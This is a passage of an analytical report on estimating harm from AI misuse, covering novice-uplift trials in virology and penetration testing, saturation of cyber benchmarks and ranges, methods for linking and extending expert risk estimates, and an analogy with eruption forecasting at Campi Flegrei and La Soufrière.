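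The computer study has weaknesses too. Only ten people answered the written questions, and they alternated between working with models and without them. Models gave an advantage on every set of problems except a virus design challenge, the set closest in subject to the Active Site trial. Novices scored 58.2% on it without models and 53.4% with them. But Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left the models less to contribute, and had accidentally omitted part of the instructions.

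A finding from the UK's AI Security Institute falls between the two kinds of study. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus. Writing a feasible protocol is closer to an attack than answering questions is, but someone still has to carry out the protocol in a laboratory.

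### When the model was the problem

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans showed in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that poor manual skill was only part of the explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they reviewed the Active Site participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA assembly task, which starts with choosing which DNA fragments to join and by which method, a choice that someone can make entirely at a computer.

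According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 people who requested materials used the wrong fragments in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) produced the correct plasmids. The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials, which implied a success rate of only 21% and made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of those 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones.

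If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This is an upper estimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that some of the failures were due to the models rather than the users. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, notes in a post for METR (2026) that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet models of that generation often gave novices wrong advice about a task that needed no laboratory. In those cases, the mistake was to infer general ability from the score.

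Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect even if beginners are as clumsy as before. The forecasters, who answered before this analysis appeared, expected little change. Their median predictions for the group with models, which now look low, were 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

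### A later trial in cybersecurity

The clearest result with a newer model comes from computer security, where the physical obstacles don't exist. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack on a network to find its weaknesses. They paired participants by experience and gave one member of each pair a coding agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours. Specialists then scored each weakness a participant demonstrated, from one point for minor information to eight for complete control of a machine.

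| | People alone | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No (one run) |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without it. The model multiplied scores by about 2.5 and success at reaching the internal network by more than four. Reaching that network matters far more to a ransomware group than points do.

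The last column poses the biggest problem for anyone who conditions a forecast on a model's own results. The model alone scored 76 points, more than the average person using it, but all the weaknesses it found were on the outer machines, while most of the people using it got further. An expert who saw only the model's score would have had little reason to expect that. The model ran alone only once, and another run might have got inside, but the comparison is a reason not to treat what a model does alone as an upper limit on what an attacker can do with it.

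The two trials differ in subject, in how new the models were and in how much the participants already knew, so the contrast can't be attributed to any one of these. It does suggest that an expert shouldn't apply a discount learned from the laboratory to cyberattacks. The same caution applies to the malware pilot, whose two groups disagreed about how far solving security challenges translates into real attacks. In the later trial, participants with a model did much better at something close to a real attack, which supports the less sceptical group. But these participants were experienced testers, and the sceptics mainly doubted whether ordinary criminals could set a model up.

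### How far to trust the experts

The forecasts of the Active Site trial give some support to expert judgement. Forecasters predicted that models would help and that most novices would fail anyway, and both predictions were probably right. Their estimates of outbreak risk rose with the size of the hypothetical effect and fell slightly when the real effect was small. Their answers also moved closer together afterwards, though nobody can check whether their estimates of outbreak risk became more accurate.

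The size of the errors is a more serious problem. Experts even misjudged which tasks were hard. Hong and colleagues expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half managed it without a language model. DNA assembly and virus production were much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested.

Experts also seem to make opposite errors about AI's capabilities and its usefulness to beginners. Most respondents in the study by Williams and colleagues had expected AI to match the best virologists years later than it did. In the laboratory trial, forecasters knew how capable the models were but overestimated what beginners would achieve with them. These errors partly cancel in an unconditional forecast. Conditioning on a score removes only the first error, so the forecast may be too high even when the expert's overall view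 of the risk is about right. The evidence for the second error is one result about beginners in one laboratory, and the cybersecurity trial gives no reason to expect the same bias in that field.

Experts are therefore most useful for estimating harm from performance, because there is no other way to estimate it. They add least when estimating performance from ability, which experiments can measure. A modeller could ask a panel only for the probability of harm given a trial result, as the institute did with its imaginary trials, and use experiments for the rest.

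### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

But experiments are slow. Righetti writes that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that companies released four leading models while it ran. A developer usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months and using the results to check what benchmark scores mean, so that developers can rely on benchmarks in between. This would suit only models that a company can restrict after release, which excludes those whose weights anyone can download.

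Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest how to make that link statistically. Uplift here is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. After trials with several models, an analyst fits a regression:

predicted uplift = a + b₁ × score on benchmark 1 + b₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

Evaluators fit the weights to the measured uplift. They can then predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores alone, and would run another trial when the prediction passes a set limit. The relevant benchmarks may differ by field, such as biology exams for one kind of attack and exploit-writing tasks for another.

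Suppose models scoring 20%, 40% and 60% on one benchmark gave uplifts of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 in three trials. The fitted line rises by 0.015 per percentage point and predicts an uplift of 2.1 for a model that scores 80%. If the last trial had come out at 2.4 by chance, the prediction would be 2.9. With two benchmarks, the fit to three trials would be perfect whatever the results, so it wouldn't be evidence that the predictions are accurate. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell how much weight each should get.

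The existing data are far too thin for a regression. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published evaluations, of which five report an uplift ratio, and only two of those say how many people or teams took part. In one Anthropic series, on reconstructing a virus, uplift rose from 1.32 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5, a trend that a regression could use. But on a different task, planning how to acquire a bioweapon, two Anthropic evaluations of Sonnet 3.7 measured uplifts of 2.1 and 1.5, a gap about as large as the whole rise across the three models.

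Each trial would also have to be large. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety, and give fivefold as an example. With the 6.6% baseline in Active Site's trial, the standard formula requires about 53 people per group to detect a fivefold uplift, and the trial was large enough for that. Detecting a doubling would take about 530 per group. Because the probabilities of success at each step of an attack multiply, doubling several of them could matter a great deal, but trials of the present size would often miss a doubling. Counting completed steps instead of finished projects would get more information from each participant.

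Every trial would need the same tasks, the same kind of participants and the same amount of training, or the regression would attribute differences between trials to differences between models. The ratio is also infinite when nobody succeeds without help. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning sign in itself, but a regression can't use an infinite value. Predicting the success rate of people with the model avoids this problem.

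Such a regression also predicts a number that experts have already linked to harm. If it predicted that 15% of novices would complete Active Site's core tasks with a new model, linear interpolation between the institute's answers for 5% and 25% would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.5%. Only the last step, from completion rate to outbreak risk, would rest on expert judgment instead of measurements, and a panel could revise it without rerunning the tests.

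## What happens when models reach the top of the test

Like a regression on benchmark scores, SaferAI's score anchors work only while the scores still differ between models. SaferAI chose Cybench in 2025 partly because the best models were far from its maximum score, but Claude Mythos Preview reached that maximum in April 2026.

### Cybench from 55% to 100%

In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 Cybench challenges it ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 100%, solving each of 35 challenges in all ten attempts. Anthropic left out the other five of the 40 challenges because of limits in its test infrastructure. With no failures in 350 attempts, we can be 95% confident that the model's average success rate on the challenges it was given is above 99%.

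The true rise may have been somewhat smaller. Anthropic found that it had marked some correct submissions as wrong, so earlier scores may have been too low. If Mythos Preview failed all five omitted challenges, it would score 87.5% on the full benchmark. The model may also have seen published solutions in training. Even so, Anthropic concludes that Cybench is "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities" and is considering whether to keep reporting results on challenges of this kind.

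Cybench can still distinguish between weaker models, and Kassianik and colleagues found that it can also distinguish between strong models on a tight budget. Many criminals probably use models weaker than the best, so SaferAI's estimates for lower scores remain useful.

### What a maximum score leaves open

A score of 100% shows only that a model's ability is at or above the test's ceiling. Statisticians call this censoring. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms has the same problem, because everyone heavier gets the same reading. The probability of harm at the top score is therefore an average over all the models that could have achieved it:

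P(harm | top score) = sum over ability levels at or above the ceiling of P(harm | ability level) × P(ability level | at or above the ceiling)

This is the earlier formula for averaging over ability levels, but the test score now gives almost no information about the weights. The score rules out abilities below the ceiling, and the modeller has to judge from other evidence how far above the ceiling a model is likely to be.

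Suppose models A and B both score 100%, but criminals' malware would work 60% of the time with model A and 90% of the time with model B. In the invented case, expected annual damage is $32 million times the malware success rate, so the true figures are $19.2 million for A and $28.8 million for B. If models like A and models like B are equally common among top scorers, the estimated success rate for both is 75%, which gives expected damage of $24 million. A regulator who bans the release of any model with estimated damage above $25 million would allow both, although B's true expected damage is over the limit.

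The right average also changes as AI improves. If nine out of ten top-scoring models resemble B a year later, the estimate rises to 87%, or $27.8 million, and the regulator would ban both models even though neither they nor their scores have changed. A modeller who kept using 75% would be increasingly wrong about new models and couldn't tell from the test scores.

This doesn't affect decisions about lower levels of risk. Both models exceed the regulator's original limit of $10 million. A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed any threshold below the test's ceiling, but it can't show how much stronger the safeguards for B should be.

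### What the "saturated" estimates assumed

SaferAI's highest estimates describe a hypothetical model that solves the hardest task the experts saw from each benchmark. Cybench has four harder challenges, and under SaferAI's method the model mostly fails at those. The experts' answers therefore apply to a model whose ability stops near the hardest task they saw. For a model that solves everything, their answers are at best a lower bound. Extending the curve past its last anchor gives very different results depending on the formula.

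SaferAI's rule for converting scores would place Mythos Preview even lower. The rule counts challenges that the developer didn't run as failures, so the model's 35 successes become 35 out of 42. This puts it at position 35, which rounds down to the human panel's anchor at position 34. The model would then get the estimate for the second-highest level, even though it never failed a challenge it was given. Modellers could avoid this by treating the missing challenges as unknown.

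The hypothetical model also solves the hardest task on BountyBench, but whether any real model can do that is less clear. The best result available to SaferAI in 2025 was five solved Detect tasks. Neither Anthropic's cyber results for Mythos Preview nor Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks includes BountyBench. In June 2026, Epoch AI wrote that no unsaturated benchmark measures how well AI finds vulnerabilities in source code, which is what Detect tests. If Epoch AI meant to include BountyBench, models have saturated it too, but Epoch AI may not have considered it. A modeller who wants to keep using SaferAI's BountyBench anchors should first run current models on the Detect tasks.

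### Why 2026 is not a fair test of the estimates

The "saturated" estimates can't yet be compared fairly with actual attacks in 2026, because they are for annual damage and complete figures can't exist before the year is over. The experts also assumed that safeguards wouldn't hinder attackers, but Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two newer products are the same underlying model, but the version open to everyone has strong cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations must apply for the other. If losses in 2026 turn out to be low, it may be because few criminals had the access the experts imagined.

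One real-world measure, Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations, was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But this measure counts flaws found, mostly by people trying to repair them, rather than attacks. The increase could mean that risk is falling if the organisations repair the flaws quickly. It is also unclear how much of the increase is due to better AI, because Anthropic's programme for partners included up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for a search on that scale.

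SaferAI's estimates for the AI agents of late 2025 will be easier to check, since the public could use those agents. But the ransomware model covers only groups of about ten people who break into smaller companies through software flaws. To check its estimates, someone would have to separate those attacks from the rest in loss statistics and estimate how many would have happened without AI.

### How common saturation is

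Cybench isn't unusual. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The paper defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best that any model has achieved.

The saturation index measures this using the gap between the best and fifth-best scores. The gap is divided by its standard error to give a ratio R, and the index is e^(−R²). It is 1 when the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as they separate. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and at least 0.9 as very high. Fourteen benchmarks reached 0.9 or more.

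Suppose the best model scores 100% on a 40-task benchmark and the fifth-best scores 90%. Akhtar and colleagues reduce the influence of test size by using the square root of the number of tasks, here about 6.3. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 6.3), or about 12 percentage points, so R is 0.84 and the index is 0.50. The same scores on a 1,507-task benchmark would give an index of 0.01.

This is partly a real advantage of large benchmarks, because more tasks make a ten-point gap more reliable. But it also means that one of the study's main findings, that larger benchmarks are less saturated, partly follows from the formula. The figure of 29 is also fairly sensitive to such choices. When the researchers changed how much test size counted, about four in five benchmarks moved to a different category, mostly a neighbouring one, although the ranking stayed similar.

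Age was the other consistent predictor of saturation, but choosing a recent test provides limited protection: 43% of the benchmarks released within the previous two years were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to help, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of a similar age.

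Why the scores have bunched together also matters to a risk modeller. The index uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it can be high even when all the leading models are stuck at 40%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. Unlike a test that models have completed, a stagnant test may become useful again when a better kind of model appears, and the estimates for its higher scores can then be used.

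### Harder tests

The most common response is to switch to a harder test, as developers have already done. In September 2026, Anthropic singled out results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on evaluations for the "Critical" level of cyber capability but none for the lower "High" level, although it has both for biology. This suggests OpenAI no longer sees the lower cyber level as an open question.

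These tests use flaws in real software, which makes them closer to real attacks than Cybench's puzzles are. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript code. A model earns up to 16 points for each flaw, depending on how much control it gains. This partial credit distinguishes between models better than pass-or-fail scoring does.

However, the ceiling is harder to identify in tests that use real software. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, but its creators told Epoch AI that probably only 60% to 70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. A model that scores 65% may therefore have nothing left to solve. On CyberGym, in which models must reproduce 1,507 known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI suspects this test is also essentially saturated. The instructions don't make it very clear that models must use only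 the given flaw, and leading models cause a crash at least 95% of the time when any flaw counts.

A test can also measure less than its number of tasks suggests. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the model gets crashes from 50 categories and has to turn one into a working attack, with five attempts starting from each category. Almost every successful attempt by Mythos Preview used the same two bugs, whichever category it started from. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than before, apparently because it no longer wasted time on promising bugs that it couldn't exploit. For its score anchors, SaferAI assumes that a model that solves a hard task can also solve easier ones, so a test like this would be a poor source of anchors.

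Some developers and testers look for unknown flaws in software that people use. This is even more realistic, but the number of flaws found depends on how much the tester spends and how many flaws remain. In curl, one of the most heavily audited programs, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. A better model might have found no more, so this measure can have a ceiling too.

After a switch to a new test, the old estimates are still as accurate as before, but they no longer apply directly to the scores that developers publish. Modellers can carry the estimates over to the new test by running the same older models on both tests. Suppose a model at the level of the pilot's Unbreakable task scores 12% on the new test, and another at the level of Just Another Pickle Jail scores 20%. The pilot's average estimates of 35.4% and 48.2% then apply to those two scores. If a new model scores 60%,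 no old estimate applies, because nobody asked the experts about a model that capable.

Testing several models from each level of the old test would make the link more reliable. If models with the same Cybench level get very different scores on the new test, the two tests probably measure different skills, and the modeller shouldn't transfer the estimates. Evaluators need to collect these results while models still score differently on the old test and developers still offer those models.

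A suite with several levels of difficulty avoids some of this work. AISI, for example, sorts its security challenges into four levels. According to The Decoder, all leading models had solved the basic tasks by February 2026, but at the expert level GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. Evaluators can add a harder level without changing the lower levels or their estimates, but they have to add it before models saturate the suite. The Decoder also reports that AISI's estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 became very uncertain because both models had saturated its suite.

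### Cyber ranges

Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. They are harder than separate challenges because the model has to find a route through several machines and complete the steps in order. Even so, by May 2026 the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners had completed both of AISI's original ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower.

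AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In the hardest, Zero Energy, the simulated company has stronger security, and AISI didn't deliberately leave any way in. The network's design had also gone through a security review, according to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that both of these OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

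Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It also notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A model that always succeeds when unopposed might often set off alarms in a real company, so modellers could treat detection as a separate node in a risk estimate. If defenders would stop 60% of such intrusions, a 100% success rate in the test would correspond to a 40% success rate against a defended network.

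Complete success is a poor basis for a curve because scores can jump from zero for one model to 100% for the next. Zero Energy, for example, went from unsolved to saturated with no intermediate scores. Counting completed steps would show more gradual progress and would also help link a range to an older test. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, so earlier models with different Cybench scores all have a completion rate of zero on that range, but they differ in the average number of its 32 steps they completed.

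Ranges have the advantage over Cybench and BountyBench of testing several nodes together. In the ransomware model, the baselines for getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights and spreading through the network multiply to about 14%. Experts could estimate the chance of completing all four steps, given a result on a range, instead of estimating each step separately. This avoids assuming that success at one step is independent of the others once the score is known. The new estimate would have to replace the four old ones, since keeping them would count the same steps twice.

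### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Instead of replacing one test with another, a modeller can combine old and new tests into an index. One way is to use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each model is and how difficult each task is at the same time. In its simplest form:

P(model solves task) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. In this invented example, all the tasks on the old test have a difficulty of 0 and all those on the new test have a difficulty of 3:

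| Model's ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% |

With 40 tasks, the old test would separate the two stronger models by less than one task, while the new test separates them by 22 percentage points. The weaker model links the two tests because its score on each is informative. An ability of 4 will mean the same next year as it does today, as long as the estimated difficulty of the old tasks stays fixed.

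SaferAI's score anchors would fit onto such a scale. Its methodology defines "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten, which in this formula requires an ability about 2.2 units above the task's difficulty. If an anchor task has a difficulty of 1, the experts' estimate for it goes at an ability of 3.2. The modeller can then look up a probability for any model on the index up to the level of the hardest anchor, including models that were never tested on Cybench. A new model may be placed far above that level, but the experts gave no estimates there, so the index can't show how much harm it would do.

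Epoch AI's cyber index depends on uneven data. Some of its roughly 15 benchmarks count only the first attempt, while others allow a model up to 16. Epoch AI had to read several scores off published charts, and it couldn't include the first completion of Cooling Tower because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps. These problems help explain the wide interval around the estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend.

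A single scale also assumes that different abilities rise together. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but could not tell how much better it was at finding them. Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploitation. SaferAI, however, used BountyBench's Detect tasks, which test finding flaws, for half the nodes in its ransomware model. Applying the index to those nodes could greatly overstate the change. Separate indices for finding and exploiting flaws would be safer, though Epoch AI's comments suggest there is little data on finding them.

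### Reading ability from solved tasks

When two models solve the same task, one may go straight to the answer while the other makes a dozen mistakes first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and elsewhere, tested whether such differences reveal which model is more able. The researchers simulated saturation by separating out each benchmark's easy tasks, which they defined as those that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. They then tried to predict how newer models would perform on the remaining tasks, using records of correct solutions to the easy ones.

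The best method had a language model compare two solutions at a time. Across 16 new models and four subjects, it reduced the average squared error from 1.37 to 0.26, so a typical error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. The result was similar for cybersecurity alone, where Cybench was one of the two benchmarks.

The improvement looks larger than it is because it was measured against a very simple forecast, which assigned every new model the average ability of the previous generation, as if AI had made no progress. A forecast that continued the recent trend would probably have been harder to beat.

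In the invented case, evidence of this kind could replace the equal weights on models A and B. If the comparisons indicate an 80% chance that a model resembles B, the estimated malware success rate rises from 75% to 84%, and expected damage rises to $26.9 million, above the regulator's $25 million limit. The experts' existing estimates still refer to the old tasks, and nobody has to build a new test. But experts still have to supply the 60% and 90% estimates, and they must have considered models above the ceiling to do so.

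A more serious weakness is that the method failed on a new kind of model, introduced in early 2025, that reasons at length before answering. The comparisons underestimated these models' ability in mathematics by two to three units, and hiding the reasoning only cut the squared error roughly in half. A safety test should above all avoid underestimating the most novel models.

Developers of the leading models also often hide the models' reasoning from outsiders. In cybersecurity, removing the reasoning raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.75. The researchers got useful predictions for six closed models without seeing their reasoning, but only in coding. Contamination could also skew the method's results, since a model that has memorised a solution may look unusually skilled.

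### Asking the experts again

Links between tests can only carry old estimates to a new scale. To estimate harm above the old ceiling, modellers have to go back to experts with harder tasks, which takes more work than any statistical adjustment. SaferAI needed eight weeks for ransomware. At that rate, repeating the work with human experts for all nine attack models, one after another, would take about 72 weeks, which is longer than models took to go from 55% to 100% on Cybench.

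A new panel should also give estimates for some of the old anchors. Otherwise, a modeller can't tell whether the new estimates differ from the old ones because the tasks are harder, the experts are different or companies' defences have changed. If the new panel gives 40% for Just Another Pickle Jail, where the pilot's experts averaged 48.2%, a modeller could shift the rest of the old curve by the same amount in log-odds, which would lower the old estimate for Unbreakable from 35.4% to about 28%. A single shared anchor is weak evidence for moving a whole curve, especially with so few experts, so two or three would be much better.

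Defences may well change between panels, partly because of the test results. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). If enough companies act on that advice, estimates that assume mid-2025 defences will be too high even for the old anchors.

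Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. A risk model needs a similar rule, which should take effect well before saturation. For example, modellers could start eliciting estimates for a harder test once any model reaches the second-highest anchor on the current one. The two tests would then overlap for a while, which is when linking them is easiest. Experts would also have given their probabilities before any model reached the new levels on the harder test, so a developer could use them as soon as one did.

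## Eruption probabilities given monitoring signals

Volcanologists also try to settle their estimates before they need them. They can't see magma moving several kilometres underground, so they infer it from earthquakes, ground movement and gas. In a crisis, officials may have only days to decide whether to evacuate a town, which leaves scientists little time to debate what a few centimetres of uplift means.

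### From unrest to eruption

An event tree divides an eruption into steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. In Marzocchi, Sandri and Selva (2008), in *BET_EF*, the steps are whether the volcano becomes restless, whether moving magma is the cause, whether the magma erupts, where the vent opens and how large the eruption is. The first three give the probability of an eruption within a set period, such as the next month:

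P(eruption) = P(unrest) × P(magma moving | unrest) × P(eruption | magma moving, unrest)

The last two steps divide that probability by location and size. If an eruption is 20% likely, and 30% of eruptions would open in the east, and 10% of those would be large, then the chance of a large eruption in the east is 0.6%.

Selva, Marzocchi and colleagues (2012), in *Operational eruption forecasting at high-risk volcanoes*, applied the first three steps to Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic depression next to Naples. Several hundred thousand people live inside it. The volcano last erupted in 1538, so no instrument has recorded what happens before an eruption there.

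When nothing unusual is happening, the model relies on past frequencies:

- **Unrest, 2.7%.** Of 306 months since 1981 that began quietly, the equivalent of 7.4 saw unrest begin. (Weak episodes count as fractions.) The model starts from complete ignorance, which adds one imaginary month with unrest and one without, giving 8.4 out of 308.
- **Magma moving, 50%.** Researchers still disagree about what caused the past episodes.
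- **Eruption, 12%.** About one in six periods of unrest at similar volcanoes worldwide ended in an eruption. If magma caused half of them, one in three of those led to an eruption. The model lowers this figure because Campi Flegrei hasn't erupted since 1981.

The product is 0.16% a month, with an 80% range from 0.004% to 0.4%. The 50% share of unrest attributed to magma is little more than a guess, but the product doesn't depend on it very strongly, because the third probability falls as that share rises. The product would be 0.24% if magma caused a quarter of unrest and 0.10% if it caused all unrest.

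### Working out a node from signals

Once a signal becomes abnormal, the model switches to current measurements. Each signal counts as 0 below a lower threshold, as 1 above an upper threshold, and as a fraction in between. This avoids the jumps that SaferAI gets by rounding scores down to the nearest anchor.

The thresholds below are from the final version for Campi Flegrei, but the readings are invented. For simplicity, the degree of abnormality rises linearly between the thresholds.

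| Signal of unrest | Thresholds | Reading | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes above magnitude 0.8, per day | 5 to 15 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Uplift over three months | 2 to 6 cm | 3 cm | 0.25 |
| Rate of uplift per month | 0.7 to 1.3 cm | 1 cm | 0.50 |

The model sets the probability of unrest to the largest degree, here 50%, so the other two signals add nothing. Selva and colleagues define unrest practically, as a state that makes scientists ask whether magma is moving, so the 50% is closer to a measure of how abnormal the volcano looks. Taking the largest degree would be a strange way to infer a hidden cause.

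At the next step, the signals do add up. Suppose the situation worsens, and the probability of unrest reaches 100%:

| Signal of moving magma | Thresholds | Reading | Degree | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep earthquakes per day | 2 to 20 | 11 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Uplift over three months | 5 to 15 cm | 10 cm | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Acid gases | Yes or no | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
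| **Total** | | | | | **1.95** |

A function with two adjustable parameters converts the total into a probability. With an illustrative function, 1 − 0.6 × e^(−0.4 × total), the probability that magma is moving is 72%. Without the acid gases, it would be 59%. If the probability at the third step were 30%, the probability of an eruption within a month would be about 22%.

The choice of function strongly affects the result. Changing the 0.4 to 0.8 would raise the 72% to 87%, with the experts' signals, thresholds and weights unchanged. Past episodes can improve the function, but only if scientists know whether magma was moving during them.

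### Five rounds of choosing signals

About 30 specialists chose the signals for Campi Flegrei in five rounds over about five years. In each round, they voted anonymously on which colleagues best understood the volcano, and the number of votes an expert received became that expert's weight. Each expert then proposed signals and thresholds. The group kept the signals with enough weighted support, gave borderline ones a reduced weight, and used the weighted median for each threshold.

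Unlike SaferAI's panels, these experts gave no probabilities. Selva and colleagues reasoned that many volcanologists have little experience with probabilities but know well what an abnormal reading looks like.

The thresholds changed considerably between rounds. The last column below shows the model's probability of unrest if the ground had risen 1.5 cm a month for three months and nothing else were unusual.

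| Round | Monthly rate of uplift | Uplift over three months | Probability of unrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 50 cm | 1 to 20 cm | 18% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 cm | 2 to 5 cm | 83% |
| 3 | 2 to 7 cm | 2 to 5 cm | 83% |
| 4 | 1.2 to 2 cm | 2 to 5 cm | 83% |
| 5 | 0.7 to 1.3 cm | 2 to 6 cm | 100% |

The experts also changed the list of signals. By the last round, they had dropped the largest earthquake magnitude, changes in gravity and the ratio of carbon dioxide to steam as signs of unrest, and had added new fractures in the ground and the temperature of one steam vent. In the final list, earthquakes of any kind suggest unrest, their depth and type suggest moving magma, and an acceleration suggests an eruption.

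After the second round, a committee wrote standard definitions, including how long each change should count, such as a week for acid gases and three months for a new fracture. The number of signals fell sharply after the third round. Some agreement was bound to follow once the experts shared definitions and had seen the earlier results, though Selva and colleagues present the drop as growing consensus. Weighting the experts equally gave similar median thresholds with a wider spread, so weighting them by votes mainly made the group look more certain.

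Selva and colleagues then ran the model on the data from 1981 to 2010. It identified the major crisis of 1982–84 and each smaller uplift that followed. The estimated probability of an eruption within a month was about 20% from mid-1982 and rose to nearly 40% between June and September 1983. Officials evacuated about 40,000 people that October, but no eruption followed.

The model's monthly eruption probabilities were probably much too high. If all of them had been right, the chance of no eruption from mid-1982 to the end of 1983 would have been under 1%, whereas the worldwide record suggests a chance of about five in six for a whole period of unrest. The evidence against the model comes from its repeated monthly forecasts, since one crisis without an eruption wouldn't normally prove a single 40% forecast wrong. Selva and colleagues note that the peak matches what some volcanologists thought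 at the time, but this is only evidence that the model reproduces expert opinion, which may itself have been wrong.

The model has also been applied to a simulated crisis, which one group of scientists designed in 2014 to test how others would respond. *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* shows the model's daily probabilities for the last five months of that crisis. The exercise can show whether the model is quick and usable, but not whether its probabilities are accurate, because people decided how the volcano would behave. In *The volcanoes of Naples*, De Natale, Troise and Somma (2020) still regard eruption forecasting as an empirical procedure with a very uncertain outcome.

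### A misleading signal on Guadeloupe

A mistaken signal contributed to one of the costliest volcanic crises of the twentieth century, at La Soufrière on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) reconstruct the crisis in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*. The volcano normally had about 15 recorded earthquakes a month, but in August 1976 it had almost 6,000. It had also begun producing steam explosions, which throw out old rock. It was unclear whether new magma was rising beneath the volcano.

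On 10 August, the volcanologist J. Tomblin estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, which made a large eruption 12.5% likely. Within days, scientists reported that 40% of the ash was fresh volcanic glass, which would mean that new magma had reached the surface. On 15 August, the island's prefect ordered the evacuation of about 73,000 people, and the next day put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

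In September, an American laboratory found no fresh glass in ash from the first explosion. The material thought to be fresh came from an eruption in about 1530. The volcano never erupted magma and nobody died, but the evacuation cost an estimated $342 million, and scientists who had contradicted each other in public lost much of the islanders' trust.

Hincks and colleagues built a Bayesian network to find out what a careful analysis of the evidence would have shown. For each signal, experts estimate how likely it is if magma is rising and how likely it is if magma isn't rising. The ratio of these two probabilities determines how much the signal should change anyone's mind. The network then uses the estimates to infer the probable cause of the observed signals. Because experts must estimate how often a signal appears without its supposed cause, they have to consider false alarms such as the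 old glass.

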